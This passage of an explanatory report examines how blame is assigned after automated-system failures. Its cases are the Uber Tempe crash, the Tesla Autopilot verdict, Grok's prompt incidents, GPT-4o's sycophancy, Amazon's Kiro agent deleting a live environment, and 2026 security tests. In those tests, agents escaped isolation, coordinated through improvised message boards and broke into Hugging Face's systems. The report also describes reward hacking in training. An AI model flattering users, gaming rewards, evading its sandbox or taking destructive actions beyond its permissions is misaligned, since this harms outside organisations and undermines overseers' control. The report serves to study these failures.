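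The agency does not assign blame, but prosecutors have to decide whether someone's conduct amounts to a crime. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. A grand jury later indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, so no jury weighed her lapse against the company's decisions, and she received three years of supervised probation.

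### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this distribution of blame a "moral crumple zone". A human operator takes the blame for the failure of an automated system over which they had little control, and this protects the system and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. One of Elish's examples was Three Mile Island.

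Vasquez fits the description less well than the operators there, because they were watching misleading instruments while she was not watching the road. She could also have taken control at once by touching the brake or the steering wheel, which would have disengaged the automated system. She had trained for pedestrians like Herzberg and had enough time to respond. She knowingly broke a clear, workable rule, which under Reason's decision tree points towards a reckless violation.

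Elish's idea fits better if "control" includes the design of the job. Uber's engineers left the hardest emergencies to the operator, even though decades of research had shown that people are poor at watching for rare failures. Its managers had also removed the colleague who might have noticed those emergencies. Vasquez had no say in either decision. An operator who had kept her eyes on the road but reacted half a second too late would have been a much clearer case of a moral crumple zone, and the same system could easily have led to that outcome.

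So Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but she should not have been the only party to face criminal punishment. The concept helps identify who has escaped blame, but it does not establish that the person who was blamed is innocent.

### Macrae's wider search

Carl Macrae, in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022), re-examined the crash using 48 documents, including the NTSB's files, Uber's own safety reviews and investigative journalism. He sorted the sources of risk into five domains:

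- Structural risks come from the way parts of a system interact. The misclassifications left the software without a predicted path for Herzberg, so it detected the emergency late, and its rules then ruled out hard braking.
- Organisational risks come from supervision, staffing, expertise and regulation. The move to one operator belongs here.
- Technological risks come from what a machine can and cannot do, such as the loss of an object's history when its label changed.
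- Epistemic risks come from what people know about the system and what they remain ignorant of.
- Cultural risks come from shared values and habits.

One of Macrae's structural patterns is the "vigilance dependency", meaning that the system is safe only while a person pays constant attention. The designers should therefore have expected Vasquez's inattention. Another pattern is that engineers could put new software on public roads before it had passed a defined set of track tests, so a programming mistake could quickly endanger pedestrians. Police calculations that Macrae cites suggest that Herzberg would have cleared the car if she had walked just another 2.1 feet (64 cm), which takes about half a second.

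Macrae also found evidence in the press reports of incentives that are missing from the NTSB's list of causes. Some operators reportedly felt pressure to drive as many miles as possible. After California revoked Uber's permission to test because the company had ignored the state's rules, Uber reportedly chose Arizona partly for its light regulation. If so, Uber sped up its testing by moving to a place where pedestrians had less protection, which is an externality because the pedestrians bore the added risk.

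Macrae calls his framework provisional because it rests on one crash and partly on contested press reports. It also doesn't weight the factors it lists, so it cannot show whether the missing second operator mattered more than the braking delay. Misaligned incentives explain some of these factors better than others. Uber had a clear reason to switch from two operators per car to one, because it could then run more cars. It had much less to gain from software that ignored jaywalkers, and poor engineering management is a more likely explanation for that.

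### What changed after Tempe

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. By the time it resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, it had acted on nearly every explanation of the crash.

Uber put a second person back in the car and made operators sign its phone policy separately. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber still relied on operators to pay attention, but no longer assumed they would do so unprompted.

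The engineers changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, allowed for jaywalkers, and braked hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. They removed the one-second delay and found a way to leave Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber also created a separate safety department and began letting any employee ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. The company expected to take four to five years to set up a full safety management system, a formal set of procedures for finding and controlling risks.

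When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with the new software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and did not hit Herzberg. If the company's own simulation is right, better software would have saved her even with Vasquez looking at her phone. An attentive operator would probably have saved her even with the old software. Either change would probably have been enough, so the facts alone do not single out one cause. Improving the software is the better way to prevent another crash, because it also protects pedestrians when the next operator is distracted.

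Governments responded less evenly. Pennsylvania published guidance in July 2018, partly because of the crash. It required companies testing above 25 mph to put two people in the car or give a lone operator extra training, but applying for a permit remained voluntary. Arizona suspended Uber's testing but had not changed its rules by the time of the NTSB's report, so another company could still test there just as Uber had. The NTSB urged NHTSA to make developers submit safety reports and to evaluate them. Only 16 developers had submitted reports voluntarily, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. To address the pedestrian's part in the crash, the city of Tempe put rocks in place of a decorative brick path on the median that looked like a walkway.

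Uber had made most of its changes years before Vasquez's guilty plea, so her conviction cannot have prompted them.

### A driver, a carmaker and a percentage

Uber could train, watch and dismiss its operators. A carmaker has less power over its customers, but it decides how its cars monitor drivers' attention and what it promises in its advertisements.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026). They had been standing beside an SUV parked on the shoulder.

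Angulo and Benavides's estate sued Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*, arguing that the company had misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was and that defects in the car had contributed to the crash. The evidence included public claims about Autopilot by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. According to Electrek (2026), a site that covers electric cars, Tesla later complained that presenting these claims to the jury had been unfair. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash case* reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer said in the closing argument that even the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people.

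The NTSB's work gives the argument some independent support. In its Tempe report, the agency listed Autopilot among product names that can add to public confusion about how automated a car is. It had earlier found that overreliance on automation was part of the probable cause of a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida. In 2017 it asked six manufacturers, including Tesla, to develop better ways to detect when drivers stop paying attention and to alert them. The Key Largo crash happened about two years later. The warning makes it hard to call a driver's inattention while using Autopilot unforeseeable, although it does not prove that McGee's car was defective.

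In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. Unlike the NTSB, which separated the probable cause from contributing factors without weighing them, the jury had to assign each party a percentage of the responsibility. That percentage determined Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which pay for the victims' losses. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share as $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies total losses of about $129 million.

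| | Whole loss | Tesla's 33% | Remaining 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | $59.0 million | $19.5 million | $39.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70.0 million | $23.1 million | $46.9 million |
| Total | $129.0 million | $42.6 million | $86.4 million |

Each percentage point of fault assigned to Tesla therefore added about $1.3 million to what it owed in compensatory damages, although nobody can measure responsibility that finely. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter rather than compensate. It did not reduce them for McGee's share of the fault, so Tesla owed $242.6 million in total, which headlines rounded to $243 million.

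### The appeal and what the verdict could change

The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and the case was still pending in November. Tesla argues that the driver's recklessness, not any defect, caused the collision (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs answer that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee and that defects had led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

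Several groups have filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free enterprise, stresses in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the jury found the driver primarily responsible, and concludes that the punitive award "has no legal basis". This does not follow from the percentages alone, because a company with a minor share of the blame can still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. The foundation's stronger claim is that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, and whether that is true depends on what the company knew and what it told its customers.

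The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, objects that the verdict would create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. In 1932 Judge Hand, who devised the negligence formula, rejected a similar defence from tug owners who pointed out that few tugs carried radios. His ruling does not bind a court applying Florida law, but his reasoning is relevant to incentives. If manufacturers can defend themselves by showing that their competitors lack a safety feature too, none of them gains legal protection by being the first to add a better driver-monitoring system.

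Two groups with a financial interest in the outcome disagree about the verdict. A manufacturers' association says it would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

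Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, supported by those of Alabama and Georgia, has proposed cutting the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages if the court upholds liability. They must mean Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, since three times the full amount would be $387 million, more than the whole verdict. Tesla would then owe $127.8 million in punitive damages and $170.4 million in all.

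The verdict orders Tesla to pay money but does not require it to rename Autopilot or monitor drivers more closely. California has also put pressure on Tesla over the name, and according to a Claims Journal headline, Tesla avoided a halt to its sales there over its marketing of Autopilot. As with Boeing's penalties, the effect on safety depends on how much a company expects to pay. If a better attention monitor cost $80 million and prevented one accident like the one in Key Largo, it would be worth having, because the whole loss is $129 million. A company that expected to pay only its 33% share would save $42.6 million, less than the monitor cost. With either version of the punitive damages added, it would save more than the monitor cost. But if only one such accident in four ended in a verdict, the company would expect to save about $61 million even with the full award, and leaving the monitor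 out would still be cheaper.

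## Three product failures and how the companies explained them: Grok, GPT-4o and Amazon's coding agent

A federal agency and a jury examined the evidence after the crashes in Tempe and Key Largo, but xAI, OpenAI and Amazon investigated their own AI product failures in 2025. xAI blamed an employee, OpenAI blamed the measurements it had trusted, and Amazon blamed a permission setting. These products were already in use, unlike the systems that failed during security testing in 2026. Much of the evidence comes only from the companies' own accounts, and the best checks on those accounts are what employees told journalists and what the companies changed afterwards.

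### Grok: one employee and one line of text

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which answers users on Musk's social network X. In February 2025, users found a new line in Grok's system prompt, which xAI left open for anyone to read. It told Grok to ignore all sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. xAI removed the line after users complained.

Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Babuschkin said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk had played no part and that the system was working as it should. Only the line's existence and its discovery by users are known from sources other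 than xAI.

According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change, which makes it harder to blame one person. Either the reviewers saw the line and let it through, in which case the review was weak, or they never saw it, and one employee could rewrite a public product's instructions alone. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer quoted by VentureBeat, publicly asked whether people could really change the prompt without review.

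How much blame the employee deserves depends on what the rules were. Babuschkin said the employee had seen negative posts on X and "thought it would help", which sounds like a misjudgement rather than sabotage. Under Reason's decision tree, an investigator would next ask whether the employee had knowingly broken a workable procedure. Babuschkin said he wished the employee had talked to him first, but he cited no rule requiring it in his quoted replies.

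Less than three months later, something similar happened. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI called this an "unauthorized modification" and said that whoever made it had circumvented the review process. VentureBeat printed the company's statement, which promised three controls:

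- xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- Additional checks would prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review.
- A team would watch for bad answers around the clock.

De Kraker had already called for the second control in the February question. xAI said that a review process existed in May and that someone got around it, but did not explain how. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI also did not explain how one person had such extensive access, or why nobody noticed at first.

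One of Grok's replies to a user contained the claim that "some rogue employee" had tweaked its prompts. This was more specific than xAI's statement, but it isn't evidence, because a chatbot has no independent way to identify who edited its instructions. Grok could have generated the reply from posts about the incident.

### Later Grok failures

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed a code update rather than a disobedient employee. According to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update, made the night before, had brought outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours. xAI's engineers experimentally removed parts of the instructions to find the harmful lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and another told it to reply like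 a human and "keep it engaging".

The update may well have been an accident, but somebody at xAI had presumably written those lines on purpose earlier. The company had also just chosen similar wording for its current instructions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI updated its public prompt over the 4 July weekend to tell Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. xAI published that change, as it had promised in May, but publishing a bad instruction doesn't stop it when the company approves of it.

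xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of Congress that the posts came "not from the underlying Grok language model itself" but from the unintended update, as Jewish Insider reports. The company then had to explain further problems with Grok 4, its newest model. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the internet and found a viral meme about MechaHitler. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports that xAI also acknowledged that Grok 4 had aligned itself with Musk's views. Those explanations concern how the model behaved, and no employee or code update appears in them.

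In the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), sixteen members of Congress from both parties noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised modification in May, when Grok questioned whether six million Jews had died in the Holocaust. They asked which of the promised checks xAI had put in place, and whether its tests had shown any sign of antisemitism before the May and July updates. These were the right questions, because a promise to review prompts means little unless someone outside the company can check that the reviews take place.

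The next major failure came from a feature xAI had launched deliberately. In December 2025 it built its image-editing tools into X, and users had Grok "undress" real women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors, and that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might sometimes produce something unexpected.

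Former employees gave the Washington Post a different explanation. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that xAI loosened its limits on sexual material while Musk promoted a new measure of success called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok. Safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers about illegal images. xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

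| Failure | Explanation from xAI or Musk | Would reviewing every prompt change have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025: Grok ignores criticism of Musk and Trump | An employee acted without confirmation | Yes, if the reviewers had caught the line |
| May 2025: remarks about South Africa | Someone bypassed the review | Yes, if nobody could bypass it |
| July 2025: praise for Hitler | A code update restored old instructions | Only if reviewers had also checked what the code update would do |
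| Winter 2025–26: sexualised images | Users may sometimes hack the prompts | No, because the company had chosen to offer the feature |

The former employees' account is good evidence of misaligned incentives in the image case. Grok's daily downloads rose 72% in January compared with December, while the women in the pictures were harmed. The account explains the earlier incidents less well. Musk began pushing the new measure after he left his government post in May, so it cannot have caused the February change, and the instruction to be "engaging" was already outdated by July. If xAI's account of the first two incidents is true, poor control over who could change what is enough to explain them.

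After the image scandal, xAI restricted some images of real people and advertised new safety jobs. Herald Business later reported that the safety team had about six members in late 2025 and had shrunk since then.

### GPT-4o: how approval became flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users quickly noticed that it praised almost anything. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring an older version of the model the next day.

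OpenAI first promised better training methods and more guardrails in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which the programmer Simon Willison criticised as "relatively thin". It published a longer review on 2 May. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) compared this review to a good report on a technical outage.

The longer review, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how user approval became part of training. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts and OpenAI scores the answers with several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings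 in ChatGPT.

An invented example shows why the weight of the new signal matters. Suppose the older signals give an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs give them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the share of the total score that comes from the thumbs, then

score = (1 − w) × older signals + w × thumbs.

When w is 0, the honest answer scores 0.8 and the flattering answer scores 0.5. Raising w to 0.5 puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.70 to 0.65. The flattering answer scores higher once w passes about 0.43, although nobody has decided that the model should flatter people.

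OpenAI didn't publish its real weights. Its early assessment was that several changes, including the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. This resembles Perrow's account of small failures that combine in a way no designer foresaw. However, the direction of the error was easier to foresee than in most such cases, because people often like being agreed with.

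### Testers without a number

OpenAI then had several chances to catch the problem. Its automated tests of behaviour looked good, but none measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on small groups of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the favourable figures over their impression and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

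Much like Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, the testers had noticed a real problem but had no measurements to weigh against the numbers that favored launching. OpenAI's launch rules made this worse. Its safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered malicious users and dangerous subjects. The company used its tests for problems such as hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

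OpenAI wrote in its review that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team had even created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if nobody entered the complaint in the formal test results. If the Slack channel existed before the launch, though, the review's phrase "felt slightly off" understates what the testers knew.

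Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a commercial reason to trust the A/B test. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for ChatGPT. Four employees said that people who tried the new version were more likely to come back each day. OpenAI's review lists "usage patterns" among the things such tests measure, but explains the launch by saying that users had liked the model. A product team could sincerely take a higher return rate as proof of usefulness, so the rate alone doesn't show that anyone knowingly put growth ahead of users' welfare, only that the error was also in the company's financial interest.

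An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month and surveyed more than 4,000 others. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This may be because lonely or distressed people use the chatbot more, but the finding was still a reason not to treat heavy use as a sign of success.

The failed update was live for only a few days, so it can't explain most of the nearly 50 mental health crises during ChatGPT conversations that the newspaper found. The older version that OpenAI restored had problems too. OpenAI described that version's answers as "more balanced", but the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding.

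### New rules for a launch

OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality block a release, even when the only evidence was proxy measurements or testers' judgement and the A/B test looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to the release process and give more weight to conversations with expert testers. It would also give some new versions to volunteers first, announce small updates and describe their known limitations.

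The first of these rules matters most because, at least on paper, a tester's serious concern can now stop a launch without numbers to support it. But OpenAI still decides whether a concern is serious enough, and outsiders must rely on its word that it applies the rule.

The commercial pressure continued. OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, was less validating, and Stanford experts judged it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but some users found it cold. In October 2025, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". An attached memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. This is evidence of the conditions in which managers will apply the new launch rule, but it came months after the April update, so it doesn't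 prove what caused that failure.

### Amazon: a coding agent with an engineer's permissions

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), stopped working in part of mainland China. AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business, and Cost Explorer shows its customers what they are spending. The Financial Times reported the incident two months later. Four people told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026).

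The unnamed employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers could also make the changes without a second person's approval, which Amazon normally required. A senior employee said that the engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention", and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". One of those outages was an earlier disruption that, according to three employees, involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer.

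Amazon rejected this account. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes the company's statement that the cause was "user (AWS employee) error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved. In a public reply, Amazon called the interruption "brief" without saying how long it lasted. It also said that no customer had contacted it about the matter, a claim for which Amazon is the only source.

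Amazon's statements about the earlier disruption are hard to follow. It first told the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error", and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It then publicly called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if an AI tool caused problems only in an internal system, but Amazon didn't explain this.

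Broad permissions explain only part of what happened in December, because an agent that is able to take an action may still have to ask first. Amazon said that by default Kiro "requests authorisation before taking any action". An engineer must therefore have approved the deletion, turned off the request, or used Kiro in a setting where the default did not apply. If an engineer approved it, that would suggest a careless approval or an unclear request. Otherwise, Amazon would need to explain why it let people run the agent on a live system without requiring approval. Kiro's activity log would probably show which of these happened, but Amazon has not released it with its replies.

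Amazon also argued that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. An engineer with that permission could have deleted the environment by hand, but that doesn't show that a competent one would have. To find out, Amazon could run a substitution test, giving the same fault to ten engineers and to ten runs of Kiro. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its statement included no error rates for work done with or without them.

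### Peer review and a weekly target

After the December incident, Amazon gave staff more training and required peer review for access to production systems, the ones that customers use. The review requirement restores the check by a second person that employees said had been missing, and it would help whether a person or an agent proposed the deletion. It depends on reviewers having time to understand the change, since a hurried reviewer may approve it without checking it.

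The employees also said Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and was closely tracking how many did. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that the company pushed staff to use Kiro, which it also sells to outside customers. In its quoted response, Amazon said it wanted customers and employees to benefit from greater efficiency, but did not directly address the target.

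A target like this encourages engineers to use Kiro, but they could meet it with one well-checked change a week, so it gives them no reason to let the tool delete things unsupervised. The employees' account includes no evidence that managers had relaxed approvals to make the tool quicker to use, or that engineers feared being marked down for using it slowly. An investigator would need evidence of one or the other to connect the target to the outage.

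Better evidence about the safeguards emerged in March 2026, after several failures of Amazon's shopping website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four serious incidents in one week. A briefing note for a meeting about the outages described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note also mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, according to a CNBC report that Fortune (2026) cites. The reports don't establish whether the deletion corrected a mistake or removed something embarrassing.

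Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this user error, but conceded that its systems had allowed the error to have "broader impact than it should have". It also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who work with AI, contrary to reports that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes. These incidents affected Amazon's shop, not AWS, so they are weak evidence about the cause of the December outage. However, they show that people inside Amazon thought its rules for AI tools were incomplete.

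### Who gains from each explanation

Blaming an employee protects the people in charge. xAI's explanation left out Musk, though the prompt favoured him, and put part of the blame on the culture of a rival, OpenAI. An unnamed employee can hardly dispute such an account without risking their job. The explanation also has a drawback for the company, because people may ask why one person could do so much. Javi Soto, an engineer at OpenAI who therefore had reason to criticise a rival, accused xAI's management of scapegoating an employee. Public blame of this kind may also discourage other staff from reporting mistakes, as Reason warned.

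When a company blames a metric, nobody has to be punished, so staff can describe what went wrong more easily. That may be one reason OpenAI's review is much more detailed than xAI's statements. OpenAI, which faced five wrongful death lawsuits by that November, also accepted that interpreting users' feedback was its responsibility, which makes its review the most self-critical of the three. But managers had chosen which metrics to collect and how much to trust them, and blaming a faulty metric lets them avoid explaining why it mattered so much whether users came back.

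Blaming a permission setting protects the product. Prospective Kiro customers hear that the agent is safe when configured correctly, and if they later lose data, Amazon can use the same argument to blame their engineers. GeekWire called Amazon's public rebuttal unusual, and the company published a second one less than three weeks later. In response, Quinn (2026) joked in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that corrections were now Amazon's fastest-shipping product. Because Amazon sells the AI, it makes sense that the company would call its own employee's action an error while insisting that AI was not at fault.

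The companies' remedies are a better guide to what they believed than their explanations are. xAI and Amazon each attributed the failure to an individual's act but announced controls that applied to everyone, so both treated it as an organisational failure. The Soviet authorities had similarly blamed Chernobyl's operators while rebuilding the reactors. OpenAI's remedy matched its stated cause more closely. None of the announced remedies changed what the company rewarded its staff for achieving.

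## The 2026 security-test breaches at OpenAI and Irregular

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can break into computer systems, to learn which safeguards it needs. During several of these tests in 2026, AI agents reached the computer systems of outside organisations. In a test that OpenAI ran itself, agents reached systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Other incidents happened in tests overseen by Irregular, an Israeli security company that works for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google.

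OpenAI mainly emphasised the behaviour of its models, while Irregular's chief executive blamed a faulty set-up and said the models had not subverted any safeguards. OpenAI has published far more than Irregular, including when its staff noticed something wrong.

### What OpenAI's staff noticed

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises devised by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes the weeks before and after the breach.

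| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an internal service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed the service. Responders found that someone had gained an administrator's control of it, took it offline and blocked the known weaknesses |
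| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved, stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

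The responders on 27 June had seen the message board, but OpenAI writes that the board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July. The technical report includes the June alert and the advice to continue, but OpenAI's blog post summarising the report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), omits both.

Hindsight makes the earliest warning look clearer than it was. An employee who saw agents leaving each other notes in May did not know that agents would attack another company in July, and Caplan's experiment with anaesthetists showed how much more harshly people judge when the outcome is bad. OpenAI seems undecided about how much to concede. In its technical report, it writes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its blog post it writes that they "should have".

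The restart is harder to excuse. By 5 July the leaders knew of an administrator-level takeover of one of the company's own services, which was enough to show that the isolation had failed, even without knowledge of the message board. They repaired the weaknesses they had found, and the tests resumed two days later. In terms of the Hand formula, the burden of waiting longer was some delay, while the takeover had just shown that the probability of another escape was not small.

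It is less clear whether the on-call staff were careless in June. The alert came on a Saturday, and OpenAI's account gives no reason for their advice. The company has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting one. If those rules were unclear in June, a competent colleague in their place might well have given the same advice.

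Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. It was inadequate from 8 to 18 July, when the agents were reaching outside systems and OpenAI did not notice. But on 27 June and 5 July the alarms worked, and the people who received them failed to respond properly.

### What the training and the test encouraged

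OpenAI attributes much of the agents' behaviour to reinforcement learning, the training method that had also made GPT-4o flatter its users. A model can earn a high score by doing the task as intended or by using a shortcut its developers did not foresee. Researchers call the use of such shortcuts reward hacking.

In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, although its tools provided no way to set one. It took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time, and training rewarded that as well. When OpenAI re-examined a training run that had contributed to the main model in the incident, it found that this kind of probing had become more common as the run went on. The company points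 out that unwanted shortcuts are hard to separate from acceptable ones, since users often want the agent to find an unexpected shortcut.

The test also lacked several safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI had to switch off the filters that block hacking requests, because they would have made the measurement pointless. But it also left out its usual instructions to stay within bounds and the second model that reviews risky actions. In experiments after the incident, agents with the instructions and software from OpenAI's products were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI could argue that a model told to be cautious may score lower, so the test would understate what a criminal could do with it.

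That argument does not apply to monitoring, which does not affect the score. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning as it works, and used them on many of its major training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitoring better at spotting such behaviour. An alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the test, and on-call staff had judged that unnecessary in June.

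The exercises were another source of trouble. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also let some agents work for far longer than its customers can run them. The longer the agents worked, the more likely they were to find the message board and join in.

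ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, cite the creators' estimate that agents cannot break into about 30 to 40% of the target programs by the intended route. If the same share of tasks is impossible, that is between 270 and 360 tasks, many more than 198. One possible reason for the gap is that OpenAI's scoring program checked only the answer, not how the agent got it, so an agent could get credit for an impossible task by taking a shortcut.

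OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But most of these had already occurred together in May, when agents in training received tasks that depended on files they could not reach, tried to get around the restrictions and began leaving messages for one another. Jingxuan He, one of ExploitGym's creators, says in Doan and Anderson's *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that models had cheated on the benchmark before but had stayed inside the test environment. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called it an "open secret" that AI developers had long expected an incident of this kind.

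### The model as the cause
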